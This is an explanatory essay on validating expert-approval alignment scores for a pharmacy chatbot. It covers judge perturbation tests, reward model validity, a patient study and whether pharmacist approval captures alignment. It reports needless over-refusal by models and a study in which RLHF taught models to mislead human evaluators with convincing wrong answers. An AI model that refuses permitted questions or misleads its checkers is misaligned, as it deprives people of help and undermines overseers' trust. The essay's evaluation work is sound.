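| Evidence | Test | Result that would count against the score |
|---|---|---|
| Content: does the score cover everything that matters? | Ask patients and outside pharmacists what a good answer needs, and compare their lists with the rubric and the queries | Many of them name something the rubric ignores, such as whether the patient can tell how urgent the problem is |
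| Convergent: does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Have actors bring medicine problems to several versions of the chatbot, and score the whole conversations against a checklist | Versions with higher approval rates do no better on the checklist |
| Discriminant: does it stay independent of other things? | Write a short and a long version of the same advice, and show them to different pharmacists | The pharmacists accept the long version much more often |
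| Predictive: does it predict results that matter? | Give members of the public realistic problems and one response each, and record what they decide to do | Accepted responses lead to the right decision no more often than rejected ones |

A check of the score's content should also cover how the score combines its parts. If the rubric adds up points for clarity, completeness and safety, a clear response that recommends ten times the right dose could still pass.

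A correlation with another measure is convergent evidence only if that measure does not share the score's weaknesses. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using arrests as a proxy for crimes. Its scores would probably correlate with those of any other program that relies on arrests, but this would be false reassurance. Two automated judges that both favour long responses would give the company the same false reassurance. The company also needs enough versions of the chatbot to compare, because with five versions, even a rank correlation of 0.9 has a p-value of about 0.08.

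A large test of convergence and discrimination suggests that the scoring method can matter more than the concept being measured. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, it tested whether two benchmarks gave more similar rankings when they shared a concept or when they shared a scoring format. Both predicted more similar rankings, but format was the stronger predictor (0.275 compared with 0.138). When the paper classified formats only by whether they used an automated judge, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and sharing a concept no longer predicted more similar rankings.

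Desai and colleagues also found a benchmark that seems to measure the wrong thing. BBQ tests for social bias with questions such as who is strong, Maria or John, when all the model knows is that both go to the gym. The correct answer is that one can't tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. Weak correlations among safety benchmarks are harder to interpret, because the benchmarks may be bad or "safety" may cover several unrelated things.

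In one of their results, models that did well on refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on benchmarks of needless refusal. A chatbot that answers every question with "ask your pharmacist" might have a high approval rate for a similar reason. As a further test of the pharmacists' score, the company should count unnecessary referrals separately.

### Edits that should change the verdict, and edits that shouldn't

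If an automated judge does the scoring, there is a more direct test. The company edits a response and checks whether the verdict changes when it should. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, a preprint from August, tried this on seven judges. They measured two rates:

$$S = P\big(J(x) = J(Tx)\big) \text{ for harmless edits}, \qquad R = P\big(J(x) \neq J(Tx)\big) \text{ for edits that matter}$$

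Here $J(x)$ is the judge's verdict on a text $x$, and $Tx$ is the edited text. Neither $S$ nor $R$ is very informative alone. A judge that accepts everything never changes its verdict, so it has a perfect $S$ of 1 but an $R$ of 0. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has an $R$ of 1 but an $S$ of 0.

The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. In the claim "the drug may reduce pain in some adults with arthritis", changing "some adults" to "all adults" increases the scope, while deleting "may" increases the strength. Either edit can turn a justified claim into an exaggeration. Reordering a claim's clauses shouldn't change the judges' decision.

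Chen and colleagues used one family of language models to write the edits, another to check them and others as judges. Three people who didn't know which sentence had been edited then labelled 478 sentence pairs by whether the second sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed. Pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time. The researchers kept 342 edits whose effect the majority had confirmed.

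On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered:

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Remove the conditions under which it held | Yes | 37.9% |
| Present one observation as a general fact | Yes | 35.8% |
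| Widen the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | Yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge ("may") | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Change the register | No | 5.3% |
| Change the format | No | 2.9% |

The 94.5% is partly a product of the design, because Chen and colleagues set the cut-off for the judges' grades so that every judge would keep its verdict after at least 90% of harmless edits. A looser cut-off would have caught more exaggerations but caused more false alarms. The informative result is the 31.9% under this restriction, since the judges still reacted to changes of meaning about six times as often as to harmless edits.

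The judges also varied widely around the average. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 56.1% of the edits that mattered, while Llama 4 Scout detected 9.3%. All seven judges were relatively small or cheap models, and stronger models might do better.

The judges detected changes of scope more often than changes of strength (38.3% compared with 26.2%, with an interval for the gap of 5 to 19 points). This was true of every judge, though for one the gap was only 0.3 points. If the gap also exists for medical advice, a judge could miss the difference between "this may be safe for you" and "this is safe for you", which a pharmacist should notice.

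Whether it exists there is unknown, because the experiment tested only one construct, scientific overclaiming. Chen and colleagues also had to drop two of their five kinds of harmless edit, padding and elaboration, because the annotators didn't agree that these were harmless. Both make a text longer, and a preference for length is a well-known fault of automated judges, so $S$ might well be lower in practice. The abstract says that scope and strength respond in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate, but the body lists this effect as not yet measured.

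### Can a program that ignores the content match the labels?

Chen and colleagues suspect that such failures have gone unnoticed because the labels used to check judges are too easy to predict. They trained simple programs to predict which of two responses was preferred in a public set of labels, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and the number of hedging words. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

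The programs matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, 62.4% of the labels in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 54.7% in RM-Bench. (The preprint gives a range of 55% to 67% across five label sets, but the fifth rates responses individually and has no agreement percentage.) RewardBench's designers tried to prevent a preference for length by making sure that the better response wasn't usually the longer one. They overcorrected, so choosing the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time. Agreement was closest to chance on RM-Bench, probably because its designers wrote each response in several styles.

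A judge that matches 70% of MT-Bench's votes is therefore less than three points better than a program that ignores what the responses say. A match rate on labels like these can't show whether a judge understands the content. The judge may not use the same shortcuts as the program, and the labels may still be right, since people may like longer answers and longer answers may often be better.

The company should run this check on its own calibration set. If most of the bad responses in it came from an old chatbot that wrote short replies, a judge could match the pharmacists by recognising the old chatbot. In the most extreme label set Chen and colleagues tested, surface features were enough to get 99.6% of the labels right. That set came from their own earlier work, and its labels depended on how the text had been produced.

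### Does a good score predict good results?

Developers use reward models to train chatbots, so one can test the score's predictive validity by checking whether a reward model that matches held-out human preferences more often than another also produces a better chatbot.

A reward model's accuracy seems to be only loosely related to the quality of the chatbot that uses it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al., 2025) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the models trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different results. Malik and colleagues (2025), who built RewardBench 2, found that its scores predict quality well when the reward model only picks the best of several finished responses, but less well when it is used for training, especially if it and the chatbot started from different base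 models.

Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give one reason. Accuracy depends only on whether the better response gets the higher score, while training also depends on how much higher. Suppose a chatbot gives a good or a bad response with equal probability. In the simplest form of training, the speed at which it learns to prefer the good one is proportional to

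$$p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}})$$

where $p$ is the probability of the good response and $r$ is its reward. A reward model that always gives good responses 0.51 and bad ones 0.50 has perfect accuracy, and the chatbot learns at a speed of 0.0025. Another gives 1 and 0 but gets them the wrong way round on 10% of queries. Its average gap is 0.8, so the chatbot learns at 0.2, which is 80 times as fast. Some training methods rescale the rewards for each query, which would remove this particular difference. The 2026 finding that finer rating scales can train better models without making the judge more accurate fits the same explanation.

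The evidence on patients is more worrying. In a randomised study first published in 2025, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Physicians had agreed on the right answers beforehand. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

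Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Transcripts showed that users often left out important details and didn't always adopt the model's correct suggestions. Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures.

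The study is limited because its participants weren't ill, its models are now several generations old, and three models are too few to show whether closer agreement with physicians leads to better decisions. Still, a match of nearly 95% with physicians' answers did little to predict how well people would do with the model. A pharmacy chatbot's score could fail in the same way if pharmacists grade its responses to well-written queries but patients send vague ones.

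### Should a system do what experts approve of?

Even a score that passed all of these tests would face an objection in principle, because it describes what pharmacists accept, while alignment concerns what a system ought to do or whose intentions it should serve. Under Paul Christiano's influential 2018 definition, for example, an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. No amount of data about pharmacists' labels can establish what a patient wants or what the chatbot should do about it.

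Suppose an 82-year-old with severe arthritis knows that ibuprofen raises her risk of bleeding but would rather accept that risk than live with the pain. She asks how to take it as safely as possible. All three pharmacists might prefer a response that tells her not to take it. A chatbot that gives this response agrees with the experts but goes against the patient's considered wish.

The score can also miss a conflict of interest. If the company sells its own brand of painkiller, for example, the chatbot might recommend that brand whenever several products would work. Pharmacists who label one response at a time would accept each recommendation, because each is medically fine. The bias appears only when someone counts how often the chatbot recommends each brand.

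Jacobs and Wallach explain why better statistics can't resolve such cases. People who agree on a concept can test their assumptions about how to measure it, but a disagreement about what the concept means is a disagreement about values. Jacobs and Wallach want people to debate those values openly instead of hiding the dispute in mathematics.

One reply is that people have delegated some questions to experts. A patient who asks whether two medicines interact wants a pharmacist's answer, so matching pharmacists serves her intention. But this reply applies only to the questions people have delegated. The woman with arthritis asked how to reduce a risk, not whether to accept it. The company can check which questions the reply covers by asking patients which ones they want a pharmacist to decide.

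A second reply is that pharmacists apply professional standards, which are already norms about what people in their role ought to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, which the people affected should help to negotiate. This reply answers the objection better than appealing to the experts' preferences, but it holds only if pharmacists judge by the standard rather than by taste. The standard itself can also be mistaken, as it was for the heart drugs of the 1980s.

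British law limits the authority of professional standards in medicine. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician hadn't told a diabetic woman that there was a 9–10% chance of her baby's shoulders getting stuck during birth. The baby was severely disabled as a result. Other doctors considered it acceptable not to tell her, but the Supreme Court ruled that patients are entitled to know about any risk that a reasonable person in their position would find significant. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the court held that doctors' professional judgment still decides which treatments are reasonable options. A rubric could divide decisions in the same way, with pharmacists deciding whether the advice is medically sound and patients helping to decide which risks it must mention.

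The company can also avoid much of the objection by claiming less. "UK pharmacists accept 85% of its responses to adults' questions about common medicines" is true whatever alignment turns out to mean. But this claim doesn't cover honesty, privacy or whose interests the chatbot serves, and readers may forget those limits. It still seems the most defensible of the three replies, and delegation and professional standards are reasons to care about it.

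### What if the experts can't check the answer?

All of this assumes that pharmacists can recognise a good response. A future chatbot might warn a patient about a drug interaction it has inferred from millions of health records. A pharmacist with three minutes per response can judge whether the warning sounds plausible, but not whether it is true.

Optimising for approval can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers trained models with human feedback or a substitute for it, then asked people to judge the models' answers within a few minutes. Training made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about a long text and by 18% on programming tasks. These evaluators lacked time rather than expertise, but experts would face a similar problem when judging a system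 that knows more than they do.

A company can estimate how many errors its experts miss by planting some. If it inserts wrong facts into 100 responses, the pharmacists might catch 60 of them. If they also reject 3% of ordinary responses because of a wrong fact, and are always right when they do, the true rate of such errors is about $0.03/0.60 = 5\%$. This is probably an underestimate, since a strong model's own errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

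Other methods help the human checkers. Khan and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The researchers knew the right answers, as in sandwiching, so the result is only indirect evidence about questions that nobody can answer. If experts can't check a claim even with help, the company has to wait for outcomes, such as whether patients who received the warning had fewer bleeds. Until then, it should leave those responses out of its alignment score and report how many it left out.

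### A validation plan

The company could write down the following plan before it collects any labels. The numbers here are illustrative, but the company should be able to justify the ones it uses.

The claim is that UK community pharmacists would accept at least 80% of the chatbot's responses to adults' questions about their medicines, and at least 90% of its responses to risky questions, and that people who use the chatbot make better decisions than they would without it. The claim doesn't cover children, long conversations or whether the chatbot favours the company's products.

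**The rubric.** Outside pharmacists and patients list what a good answer needs. The company revises the rubric on practice responses and then freezes it.

The test uses 400 random queries from the latest logs, one per patient, and 200 risky ones. Three pharmacists, chosen at random from a panel of twelve with different employers, label each response. That makes 1,800 labels, or 90 hours of work at three minutes each. Each set of queries passes only if the lower end of its 95% Wilson interval is above the rate claimed for it. To meet that standard, at least two of the three pharmacists must accept the response for at least 336 of the 400 random queries and 189 of the 200 risky ones.

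The company takes 100 further responses that pharmacists have accepted and makes two copies of each. One copy has a harmless change, such as reordered sentences, and the other has a dangerous one, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning. Two pharmacists from outside the panel confirm which is which. The automated judge must give at least 90 of the harmless copies the same verdict as the originals and reject at least 80 of the dangerous ones. It must also pass the alternative annotator test and, on a set with equal numbers of good and bad responses, clearly beat a program that uses only length and formatting. The panel labels a sample of the edited copies too, without knowing they are edited or seeing two versions of the same response.

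Members of the public receive realistic problems and decide what to do, using either the chatbot or their usual sources. The company needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct decisions. If the chatbot's users do no better, the company drops its claim about decisions, even if the approval rate is high.

The report should give each of these results separately, with intervals, including the failures. It should also state how the company recruited and paid the pharmacists, how often they agreed before any discussion, which queries it left out and why, and any change to the plan. The individual labels should be public unless privacy prevents it.

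Suppose the results come in as follows:

| Test | Result | Needed | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries accepted | 344 of 400 (82% to 89%) | 336 | Yes |
| Risky queries accepted | 180 of 200 (85% to 93%) | 189 | No |
| Judge keeps its verdict after harmless edits | 94 of 100 | 90 | Yes |
| Judge rejects dangerous edits | 61 of 100 | 80 | No |
| Correct decisions, chatbot compared with usual sources | 71% and 62% (gap of 2 to 16 points) | Gap above zero | Yes |

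The company can say that pharmacists accept most of the chatbot's ordinary responses and that the chatbot helped people make better decisions in a simulation. It can't make its claim about risky queries, so it should send those to a pharmacist and test the new arrangement. The company also can't rely on this judge to monitor the chatbot after release, because the judge would miss about four in ten dangerous changes.
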